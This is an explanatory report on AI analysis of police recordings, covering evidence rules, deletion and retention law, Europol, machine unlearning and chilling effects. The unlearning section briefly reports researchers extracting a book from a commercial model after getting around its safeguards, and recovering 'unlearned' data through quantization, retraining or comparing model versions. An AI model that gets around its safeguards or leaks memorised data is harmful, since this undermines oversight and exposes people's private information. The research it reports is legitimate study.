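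In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and require notice to the other side. The draft would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the explanatory note that Furman published with the draft, judges should ask whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually exclude the result unless tests show a low error rate.

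This version would probably cover a risk score or an inferred link. It might not cover an English transcript, because transcribing English doesn't require an expert.

The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the committee instead planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule and a companion rule on deepfakes were needed. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

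Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. An officer then couldn't repeat the software's conclusion about B unless an exception applied. Furman reports the committee's view that hearsay law is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That difficulty could equally be a reason to exclude the output. Deciding which exceptions would apply is harder. Bellin's change might achieve little if, for example, courts treated routine alerts as business records.

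### A disclosure list for B's lawyer

Without a special rule, B's lawyer has to ask for the information needed to test the software, preferably before B considers a guilty plea. Several of these requests come from the committee's draft note and from a list that the lawyer Robert Thies sent to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. If prosecutors can't answer, B's lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the output and limit the prosecution to the original recordings and live witnesses.

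1. **The first lead.** What first drew police to B, and when? Prosecutors should ask every agency involved and state in writing whether any software contributed.
2. **The source material.** Request the original recordings, posts and interviews, with the warrants, wiretap orders and applications behind them.
3. **The system.** Request its name, maker and version, the settings and alert threshold, and the name of the person who ran it.
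4. **The instructions.** Request every search, question and prompt that officers entered, and the data they gave the software.
5. **All the results.** These include earlier drafts, alerts about other people, other possible voice matches and anything that pointed away from B.
6. **The basis for each link.** Which event produced it, who witnessed that event, and did any police label affect the result?
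7. **Error rates.** Request the detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision on similar recordings, including results for B's language and dialect. Ask who ran the tests and whether the company paid for them.
8. **Human review.** What did reviewers see, did they listen to the recording, and what did they correct or reject?
9. **Records and access.** What did the system keep or delete, and can a defence expert rerun the analysis? If the company claims a trade secret, the judge can order the expert to keep it confidential.
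10. **A witness.** Who will explain the method in court, and can that person answer questions about how it applied to B?

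## Decide what is kept, corrected and deleted

Suppose prosecutors drop the case against B, and a judge orders police to delete the recording of one call, in which B thanked A for driving to a family dinner. By then the system has made many other things from that call, and an order that mentions only "the recording" misses most of them:

| Copy | What it contains | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
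| Original audio | Both voices, in full | Yes, unless it comes from a wiretap, which has its own rules |
| Working copies and backups | The same audio | Only if the order says "all copies" |
| Transcript | The words, including the software's mistakes | Probably not |
| Voice models | Numbers that identify A and B by their voices | No |
| Summary | The software's account of the call | No |
| Search index | Each passage of the transcript, stored as words or numbers | No |
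| Link | A line between A and B on a chart | No |
| Risk score | A number that rose because of the link | No |
| Export | Any of the above, held by another agency | No, and the judge may have no power over that agency |
| Trained model | Weights that the call changed slightly | No |

If police delete the transcript of a call but keep the search index, someone may still be able to recover what was said. Many indexes turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a detective who types "getaway" also finds "drove off". In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that a program could reconstruct 92% of short passages word for word from such numbers.

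Links and scores change only when the software recalculates them. In the earlier example, B's four calls gave the link to A a weight of about 1.9, of which the newest call contributed 1. If police delete that call, the weight should fall to about 0.9, but it won't if the software kept only the total.

A better order would tell police to delete every copy of the recording and everything derived from it, recalculate the links and scores that used it, ask every recipient to do the same, and report in writing what they couldn't remove. Police can comply only if the system gives each call an identification number and attaches that number to everything made from the call. A buyer can test this by loading an invented call and then trying to delete it and everything made from it.

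### American retention rules

If the call came from a wiretap, the original recording must be kept for at least ten years, and after that only a judge can order it destroyed. The rule, which Chief Judge Kaufman quoted in a federal appeals decision, also requires police to give the judge the recordings as soon as the wiretap order ends. The judge then has them sealed and decides who keeps them. According to *United States v. Abraham*, Congress wanted to ensure that the recordings would be admissible as evidence and that courts would treat them as confidential.

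The Wiretap Act sets no maximum time for keeping wiretap files. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona has its clerk send prosecutors a yearly list of wiretap files sealed more than 12 years ago. Prosecutors have 60 days to answer and must consider factors such as whether a recording matters to a death penalty case. A court without such a routine could keep the files indefinitely because nobody asks about them.

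The seal also covers only the recording. The Act lets police make duplicates to use and share, and it doesn't require them to delete transcripts, summaries or charts. So the most accurate version of B's words may be sealed while less accurate versions stay searchable. It would make more sense to keep the sealed audio and remove the rest from the live system when the case ends.

A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, is stricter about shared intelligence. It contains the reasonable suspicion rule that the judges cited in Diaz Ortiz's case, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires the information to be relevant to the suspected crime. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a review within five years. Whoever decides to keep an entry must record their name, the date and the reason. NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* recommends that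 each entry also show the type of crime and a level of confidence.

If police applied the regulation properly, they wouldn't list B as a suspect on the basis of calls between cousins. They could still mention B in A's entry as identifying information, if they labelled that information as non-criminal and didn't treat it as grounds for suspicion. But as BJA's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015) explains, the regulation governs only systems that several jurisdictions share and that receive money under a particular federal crime law. Many other agencies follow it voluntarily. It doesn't cover ordinary case files, and federal law sets no general limit on how long a jail may keep recorded calls.

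### Facts and assessments in European law

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers police files of every kind. Article 5 requires time limits for erasing personal data or for reviewing whether police still need it. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to the case of a Bulgarian given a suspended sentence for lying as a witness. The court held that police can't keep convicted people's fingerprints, photographs and DNA until death without periodic reviews and a right to erasure.

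Under Article 6, police must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims, and others such as witnesses and associates. A system could then set a shorter time limit for keeping D's details than for keeping A's.

Article 7 requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments, again as far as possible. The difference determines what B can challenge:

| Entry | What kind of claim it is | What B could ask |
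|---|---|---|
| B's phone called A's on Saturday at 14:10 | A fact that phone records can confirm | Was B the one using the phone? |
| D said that B was with A on Friday | A fact about what D said, which may be mistaken | Did D really say so, and how did D know? |
| B belongs to A's crew | An assessment | Who or what concluded this, and from which facts? |

Police can correct a wrong time by checking the phone records, but no record shows whether an inferred association is true. If the entry lists the evidence for the association, police should withdraw the entry when that evidence proves wrong. For example, if the only evidence was a call that the software mistranscribed, they should withdraw the conclusion along with the transcript. If the entry isn't labelled as an inference and doesn't list its evidence, the next agency will probably treat the conclusion as a fact.

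The Maher Arar case shows how much harm that can do, although it didn't involve AI. In October 2001 Canadian police watching another man saw him meet Arar, an engineer, at an Ottawa café. They later asked American officials to look out for Arar and his wife, describing them as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In 2002 the United States sent Arar to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found that police had no basis for the description and had shared information without the usual written restrictions on its use.

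Software can produce similar descriptions of thousands of people. The duty in Article 7 is meant to warn readers that an entry is a judgement. Exempting these descriptions because a program's conclusion isn't a "personal" assessment, as a police force might argue, would defeat that purpose. A force should label inferred links as assessments and name the software and version that produced them.

### Europol's unsorted data

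Europol, the EU's police agency, receives data from national police, sometimes including everything on a seized phone. It is supposed to sort the people in this data into categories such as suspects, contacts, victims and witnesses. *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022) explains that the largest datasets were not sorted this way, partly because of their size. A plumber whose number was in a suspect's phone could therefore stay in Europol's files even though nobody had connected him with a crime.

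The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and admonished it in September 2020. On 3 January 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime (EDPS, 2022). The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and a year to deal with those it already held. The Guardian reported that Europol's archive held at least four petabytes, or four million gigabytes.

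Europol objected that the order would affect its ability to analyse complex datasets for national police. IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) also quotes the EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, who called the potential risk "huge". Their concern was reasonable, because investigators can't always tell within six months whether an unknown phone number belongs to a plumber or a drug dealer. That justifies giving them more time to sort the data, but it doesn't justify letting them keep it unsorted.

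The EU changed the law before the year was up. An amended Europol regulation, in effect from 28 June 2022, gave Europol 18 months to sort new data, extendable to three years. *General Court* (Wahl, 2023) describes two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, that let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent.

The EDPS sued the European Parliament and the Council, which had passed the law. The EDPS argued that the two articles undermined legal certainty, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, and that they made its order practically worthless. In September 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the articles were lawful, because it found that they didn't directly affect the EDPS's own legal position (CJEU, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)*, 2023).

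The EDPS appealed. Riehle, in *AG*, reports that in May 2025 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, concluded that the EDPS should be able to sue. On 17 November 2026 the Court disagreed. According to Baldari's *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (2026), the Court reasoned that the EDPS has a limited mandate because it is not one of the EU's constitutional bodies. The EDPS therefore had to show that the law directly affected its own legal position, and the judges found that it had formally lost no powers.

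After the ruling, the EDPS can still issue orders, and the Court did not approve the change of law or Europol's handling of the data. Alexandersson (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless. But if lawmakers overturn another order, the EDPS will probably have to rely on someone else to challenge them.

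Individuals have had little success in suing Europol. Statewatch's *Europol silences critics with expensive private law firm* counts 11 cases brought by individuals since 2023, only one of which the courts considered admissible. In an older case that ended in 2024, the Court of Justice awarded €2,000 to Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman whose intimate messages had leaked to the press after Europol extracted them from his phones. Kočner could point to a specific leak, but people whose data is in an unsorted dataset may never learn that they are in it.

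### Europol in 2026

Europol may have kept some data outside its official systems. Drawing on leaked emails, internal documents and whistleblowers, CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* reported in May 2026 that the agency had apparently run a "shadow IT" system containing large amounts of sensitive data. Insiders said staff had secretly used one tool, Pressure Cooker, for years. In July the campaign group Front-LEX asked the EDPS to ban such systems. If the reports are right, a deletion order that covered only the official database would have missed this data.

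On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed another Europol law. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, points out that member states must now send only "necessary" information, while one article of the proposal would require them to send "any data" on crimes within Europol's remit. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) says the proposal would let Europol collect data on people outside any investigation and decide later whether it was relevant. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) objects that the proposal would make routine what the 2022 law allowed only as an exception.

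The European Commission (2026) proposal would keep the categories. If strong evidence moved someone to a different category, Europol would have to delete any data that the new category doesn't allow. This would help only people whom Europol has already put in a category. The EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits on purposes and retention, according to Eunews. Parliament and the member states can still change the text.

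### Catt v. United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights has rejected the argument that a database is too big or awkward to clean up. John Catt, a peace campaigner born in 1925, had no convictions. He often went to protests against an arms factory in Brighton, where some other protesters committed crimes. A police database on domestic extremism held 66 entries from 2005 to 2009 that mentioned him. Some described his appearance or noted that he was sketching the scene.

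In 2010 Catt asked police to delete the entries, and they refused. The British Supreme Court sided with the police in 2015, partly because it considered the intrusion minor. In January 2019 the European court unanimously held that keeping the entries violated his right to private life.

The judges accepted that police had a good reason to collect information about the protests. But they judged the storage separately, as in the case of the Swiss businessman's index card, and required particular justification for it because the entries revealed Catt's political opinions. Police had set no maximum period for keeping the entries and could not show that their reviews had worked in his case. They also held more entries about him than the British courts had been told about.

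The government had argued that finding and editing all the entries would be too much work. The Court replied that a state can't build a database that is hard to edit and then use the difficulty as a reason to refuse deletion. That reasoning applies equally to a police force that can't trace which links and scores came from B's call.

### Removing a call from a trained model

Police can erase a transcript from a database, but nobody can pick out what B's call contributed to a trained model. During training, each call slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later calls change the same weights again.

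How much of a call a model retains depends partly on how often the same words recur in its training data. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they extracted nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, after getting around its safeguards. That book appears many times online. A model trained on jail calls is more likely to memorize a nickname or phone number that comes up in hundreds of conversations than B's thanks to A for driving, which B said only once. A model that only flags calls can't repeat B's words, but it may still have learned from them to flag similar callers.

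*Machine unlearning* means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It takes much less computing power than retraining, but it often hides information without removing it. In a paper presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by rounding their weights to fewer digits, a common way to reduce the computing power needed to run them. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that the rounding largely undid it. In another 2025 paper, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly removed material by briefly training models on loosely related text.

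The surer method is to take the call out of the training data and train the model again from scratch. Developers can reduce the retraining by dividing the data among, say, 20 separate models and combining their answers, so that only one has to be retrained after a deletion. They must also destroy the old version. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone who has both versions can compare them to help extract the deleted text.

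Keeping such data out from the start is better still. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing knowledge. Personal data is different, and no filter catches everything, but a police force can easily exclude a whole class of recordings, such as wiretaps and calls by people who aren't suspects. The force should also keep a list of what went into each model, because B couldn't reliably find out by questioning the model. Even strong tests for whether a text was in the training data have had limited success on large models.

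Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that authorities may order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. Its opinion concerned the EU's general data protection law, so it is less certain that authorities could order the erasure of police models. A contract that requires the vendor to retrain the model on request would be more dependable.

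### The argument for keeping recordings

Deletion can also hurt the innocent. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison in England for a rape he didn't commit. Police had destroyed the victim's clothing, but a forensic archive still held samples from it. DNA from those samples pointed to another man, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. An interrogation recording could also help an innocent suspect by showing that a detective mentioned the red car first. Defendants also need the underlying data to challenge software such as Cybercheck, whose maker didn't keep it.

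American law does little to make police keep material like this. In Arizona v. Youngblood (1988), the Supreme Court held that destroying potentially useful evidence violates due process only if police acted in bad faith. Cold cases are another reason to keep material for a long time, since a remark that seems irrelevant when it is recorded could identify a killer 20 years later.

These are good reasons to keep recordings, but not to let any detective search them. *Sealed storage* preserves the recordings while restricting access. When a case ends, police move the material out of the live system, and someone independent of the investigation holds the key. A judge opens it for a stated purpose, such as an appeal or new evidence in an old murder, and the defence can apply on the same terms as the police. The system logs every opening, and the seal has an end date.

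Most derived data doesn't belong in sealed storage, because software can make a new, probably better transcript from the audio. The exception is anything police acted on. If a score led to B's arrest, B may need that exact score in a lawsuit years later, so a copy should go into the sealed case file.

Sealing still protects privacy less than deletion does, because hackers can steal sealed recordings and a legislature can unseal them, as the EU did when it let Europol use data that Europol had been told to erase. A long seal therefore makes sense for A's interviews and for any calls that a court might need. Once the legal minimum has passed, keeping hundreds of calls in which B talks about children and dinner is hard to justify, even under seal.

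### How B learns of an entry and gets it corrected

B can't contest an entry without knowing about it. The American regulation on shared intelligence doesn't require police to notify the people listed, and federal agencies may exempt criminal investigation files from the access and correction rights in the Privacy Act of 1974. Some states have gone further, including California, which began requiring police to tell most people before adding them to a shared gang database after the audit that found infants in CalGang. Californians who object can go to court if police refuse to remove the entry.

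In the EU, B can ask the police whether they hold data about B and what it contains. Police may refuse in order to protect an investigation, and sometimes don't have to confirm that any data exists. B can then ask the data protection authority to check. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that B must be able to challenge the authority's conclusion in court. These rights don't help B if police search only their official systems. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026) reports Front-LEX's argument that access requests are futile when Europol holds the data elsewhere in another form.

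When B objects, the remedy depends on the entry. Police can keep the record that B phoned A, because the call took place. They should delete "member of A's crew" if nothing supports it. If B disputes a fact and nobody can establish who is right, the directive requires police to restrict the entry, which means they keep it but take it out of ordinary use.

The correction then has to reach everyone who received the error. The American regulation requires those who run an intelligence system to tell recipient agencies about changes that involve errors or corrections. The directive requires police to notify recipients, who must then correct, erase or restrict their own copies. Police can notify every recipient only if they log every export, including summaries and charts.

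Even a public correction may not be enough. After the inquiry cleared Arar, the Canadian government apologised and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars, but the United States kept him on its watchlist. A correction notice about B should therefore identify the wrong entry and ask each recipient to confirm which links, alerts and scores it has recalculated. B should also get a copy to show any border officer who still sees the old entry.

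## Measure the effect on lawful speech and contact

A surveillance system can change what people say even if it never raises an alert about them. B may phone A less often after learning that software scored their calls. C may delete old photographs and stop tagging friends. If D sees another robbery, D may tell nobody. When people give up lawful speech or contact because they fear surveillance, this is called a *chilling effect*.

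If A stops discussing stolen goods on the phone, the system has deterred crime rather than lawful speech. B might stop calling because the cousins have quarrelled, not because of surveillance. Surveillance can also deter only some of a person's lawful speech. C might keep posting but avoid politics, and B might phone as often as before but never mention a relative's drug problem.

### Why the loss is hard to count

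A police archive holds the calls people made and none of the calls they decided against. Researchers have to infer the missing speech, usually in one of four ways:

| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic before and after a disclosure | Records what people did | Other events may explain the change |
| Survey experiment | Tests whether a reminder of surveillance causes a change | People only say what they would do |
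| Interviews | Explain what people gave up and why | The people who agree to talk may be unusual |
| Sworn statements in lawsuits | Give specific examples that the other side can challenge | Lawyers pick the witnesses who help their case |

A traffic study can show that behaviour changed and interviews can suggest why, so a claim is much stronger when the two agree.

### Studies of reading and posting

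In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the leaks. The articles were on terrorism-related topics, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic dropped by nearly 30%, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. It dropped further for the topics that survey respondents had rated most sensitive.

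Very few people who look up car bombs plan to build one, so nearly all the lost reading was lawful. We can be less sure that the leaks caused the loss. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic shortly before the leaks. Penney found no similar drop for articles on less sensitive subjects, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation, but fading interest in terrorism is still possible. The study also measured only reading, and someone who avoids an article may still speak freely.

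Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. After the leaks, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. But in a 2015 study of web use, Sören Preibusch found that interest in privacy rose only briefly and that people's habits hardly changed. Both findings could be right if people avoided a few sensitive topics but didn't install privacy software.

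In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors what people do online. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they were to respond to it. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. When reminded of the monitoring, these people were more willing to speak if they thought the majority agreed with them, and less willing if they thought they were in the minority.

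The participants only predicted how they would react to one invented post, and 255 people is a small sample to divide by attitude to surveillance and by majority or minority opinion. Still, the result suggests that people can approve of surveillance and also censor themselves because of it, so a favourable opinion poll doesn't prove that a police force's system silences nobody.

For a 2024 study, Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met and trusted. Interviews can reveal lost friendships that traffic counts would miss. But both governments have used violence against their opponents, so people there have more to fear than most people in Boston or Leeds.

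Repression can also fail to silence people. In a 2020 study of Saudi Arabia based on more than 300 million tweets, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that Saudis whom the state had imprisoned for dissent posted less criticism after their release, but their followers posted more. A researcher who looked only at the total would have missed the drop in criticism among those who had been imprisoned.

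None of these studies tested software that police use to analyse calls or interviews.

### Professors and students

Two American lawsuits over the monitoring of non-citizens' posts contain much more specific evidence. In both, the government also made arrests and public threats, so the cases can't show how much of the fear came from software.

The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrest and deportation of students and academics who supported Palestinians. The Knight Institute, which brought the case for them, says on its page *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* that some non-citizens pulled out of academic conferences and stayed home from protests.

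Two professors testified about such effects at a trial in July 2025, the Associated Press reported. Megan Hyska, a Canadian, said she had scaled back her activism. Nadje Al-Ali, a German, said she had cancelled plans to work in Iraq and Lebanon and dropped an article that would have criticised Hamas from a feminist point of view. The government is unlikely to have objected to criticism of Hamas, but people who don't know exactly what will get them into trouble tend to avoid the whole subject.

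The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has relied on a statute that allows deportation when someone's presence has "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the policy existed and was meant to chill pro-Palestinian speech. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* quotes his finding that officials had acted "intentionally and in concert". In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the First Circuit suspended that part of the order.

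The case is on appeal. In its August brief, AAUP (2026) argues that non-citizens keep their right to political speech even when they face deportation, and that immigration statutes don't prevent the courts from hearing the case. At the end of November 2026, the parties were waiting for an oral argument date.

### What union members stopped doing

The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students, sued the State Department and other agencies in October 2025 with two other unions. They allege that the government uses AI to search non-citizens' posts for opinions it dislikes. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) includes surveys of the three unions' members:

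| Union | Respondents who knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media use | Non-citizens who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

Of the 770 UAW respondents, 384 had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted accounts. The survey also found that 313 had become less willing to appear in photographs that others might post, and 169 had unfollowed an account or group. One student cut online activity by about 75% and stopped promoting fundraisers for Doctors Without Borders and the Red Cross. Another deleted posts from a private account that didn't use the student's real name.

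The fear also affected people the government couldn't deport. Of the UAW respondents who changed their behaviour out of fear for themselves or others, 275 were worried about international students they knew. For example, C might stop tagging A to protect A, even if C has nothing to fear.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect on union members as a whole. The UAW has about 120,000 members in higher education, but only a little over 1,000 members answered, and people who had changed their behaviour had more reason to respond. The table also leaves out everyone who hadn't heard of the monitoring. Including them would lower the share of teachers' union respondents who changed their behaviour from 33% to 20%. The surveys can't show the net effect on speech, because some members, especially citizens, said the monitoring had made them more active in their union.

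The difference between citizens and non-citizens is more persuasive. Among UAW respondents, 84% of non-citizens had changed their social media use, compared with about half of those who didn't report being non-citizens. We would expect this gap if fear of deportation were a cause, though non-citizens in universities may also differ from other members in other ways.

The government's main reply was that the unions had no right to sue. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) objected that the unions had offered combined survey results and short descriptions of anonymous members, and that none of these members faced an imminent and credible threat. It also cited a March 2025 State Department cable telling consular officers that they could not revoke a visa merely because they suspected someone was ineligible.

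Officials also encouraged the fear, which may have kept that cable from reassuring people. In October 2025 the State Department posted that the social network Bluesky "is a great place to research visa revocations". The immigration service says it completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, so most non-citizens probably faced a small risk of one. But someone who could lose a home and a degree may still reasonably stay silent.

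On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so it can proceed (EFF, 2026). EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital rights group that represents the unions. The judge has not decided whether the programme is lawful or whether the surveys are accurate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

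### Why American courts often refuse to hear these cases

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Two Supreme Court decisions make standing hard to prove in surveillance cases.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army programme that collected information about civilian protests. The Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a "subjective" chill is not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. If B stops phoning A after reading about police software in a newspaper, B probably has no case under *Laird*.

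In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. Some had flown abroad to speak to clients and sources in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had not shown that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending". They also could not rely on the cost of the flights, because they had chosen to spend that money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

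The decision puts people in a difficult position because they can't prove that a secret programme has selected them. The government had told the Court that prosecutors would notify defendants when using such intercepts against them, and that the defendants could then challenge the law. Prosecutors weren't giving that notice at the time, and started only later in 2013.

The unions overcame these obstacles by claiming more than chilled speech. The headings of their brief opposing dismissal, published by EFF, list discrimination against particular opinions, threats by officials, demands that people disclose their accounts, and the loss of speech that other members had a right to hear. Hellerstein found that the unions could sue both on behalf of their members and for harm to themselves.

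A similar suit failed in June 2025, when an appeals court rejected a challenge by two documentary film organisations to a rule that makes visa applicants list their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that, even if the rule had injured the organisations, they hadn't alleged that winning would remedy the injury. Anyone who wants to challenge a police system should therefore keep a dated record of what they planned to say, why they dropped it, and what would make them willing to say it.

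### The European approach to secret surveillance

In Klass v. Germany (1978), the European Court of Human Rights let five German lawyers challenge a wiretapping law without showing that anyone had tapped their phones. The Court reasoned that the threat of secret surveillance itself restricts free communication for everyone who might be subject to it.

In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights set out when a person can challenge a law that allows secret surveillance. The law must be able to affect them, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a communications service. They must also show that their personal situation puts them at risk of surveillance, unless their country offers no effective way to challenge it. Zakharov, an editor, won without proving that the Russian authorities had intercepted any of his calls.

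This approach gets people into court but doesn't guarantee that they win. The lawyers in *Klass* lost because the Court found Germany's safeguards adequate. The Court asks whether the law limits surveillance and provides proper supervision. It doesn't need to count how many people have stopped talking, so a government could win or lose whatever the number.

### Families and trial preparation on prison calls

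People on prison calls usually know they are being recorded, so they don't face the difficulty the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had in proving they were monitored. It is harder to tell whether AI analysis, such as the Securus model, makes them say less than recording alone already did, and there is little direct evidence either way.

Phone companies have the records needed to measure how AI monitoring affects prisoners' calls. Suppose prisoners at one jail make an average of 20 calls a month, and this falls to 17 after the jail announces that AI will analyse their calls. At a similar jail without the software, the average falls from 20 to 19. The estimated effect is two fewer calls per prisoner each month, because the average would probably have fallen by one anyway. Call prices must stay the same at both jails throughout, so a simple comparison of calls before and after the new price caps took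 effect in April 2026 would not work.

A count of calls would miss a prisoner who phones home every evening but no longer tells his wife that he feels depressed. Using software to track which topics callers stop discussing would make the surveillance worse. Anonymous interviews with prisoners and their relatives would be better, provided the jail doesn't choose who takes part or see the answers.

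Lost contact may affect the public as well as families. Minnesota's corrections department followed 16,420 people released from prison between 2003 and 2007. After allowing for other differences, it found that those who had received visits were 13% less likely to be convicted of another serious crime. This finding may not apply to phone calls, and people with supportive families may do better anyway. Still, a prison that discourages contact could increase crime.

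Besides putting calls with lawyers at risk, recording jail calls makes it harder for defendants to prepare for trial. Suppose A remembers buying petrol across town at the time of the robbery and wants B to look for the receipt. Defence lawyers routinely tell clients not to discuss their case on a jail phone, because prosecutors can listen. If A follows that advice, he has to wait for a visit to ask B, and by then the petrol station may have erased its camera footage. A defendant who can afford bail avoids this delay because he can ask B at home.

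In People v. Johnson (2016), New York's highest court let prosecutors use the jail calls of a man who was held because he couldn't afford bail. AI increases the disadvantage for people in his position, because software can find a remark about a receipt in calls that prosecutors might never have had time to hear. A jail could reduce this harm by keeping calls about a pending case out of prosecutors' searches unless a judge approves.

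### Witnesses and victims who stay silent

Interviews depend on people's willingness to talk, so police work also suffers if witnesses fear what software will do with their words. D might reasonably refuse a second interview after learning that the first one put D on a chart beside A. A woman who has reported a violent partner might not do so again if she read that the British homicide project used the age at which people first appeared as victims.

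No good study has measured whether such fears keep people from talking to police. The closest example from the union case concerns an immigration interview. UAW's complaint describes a member on a student visa who has put off applying for permanent residence, fearing that officials would make an arrest at the interview or reject the application because of the member's public support for Palestine. This is one person's account, and a visa holder has different worries from a crime victim, but it shows how monitoring political opinions can keep someone away from an official interview.

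Research on other causes of distrust shows how uncertain the effect could be. In 2016 Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk estimated that people in Milwaukee made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls after a newspaper revealed that police had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. In 2020 Michael Zoorob showed that the effect was no longer statistically significant without the final week of data. Desmond and his colleagues defended their conclusion, but a finding that depends on one week of data is a weak basis for policy.

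Immigration enforcement may be a closer comparison, because it also makes people worry about where their information will go. Elisa Jácome found that Hispanic residents of Dallas reported slightly more crimes after the federal government narrowed its deportation priorities in 2015.

Unreported crimes are easier to measure than missing posts because victim surveys ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In the United States, victims report only about half of violent crimes. A city that starts using AI on interviews could commission such a survey before and after, compare the results with those of a similar city, and ask people who didn't report crimes why they stayed silent.

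The city could also run an experiment in which researchers describe the same burglary to everyone in a random sample, but tell only half of them that software would analyse their statement and might use it in a risk model. If fewer people in that half said they would report the burglary, the city would have an early warning that the software may deter reporting, though people may behave differently after a real burglary.

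### Separating deterred crime from deterred speech

Police can fairly reply that surveillance is supposed to deter some conversations. If prisoners stop using the phone to threaten witnesses or arrange drug deliveries, the software has worked even if it never raises an alert. A sheriff who sees fewer calls after introducing the software may consider that a success.

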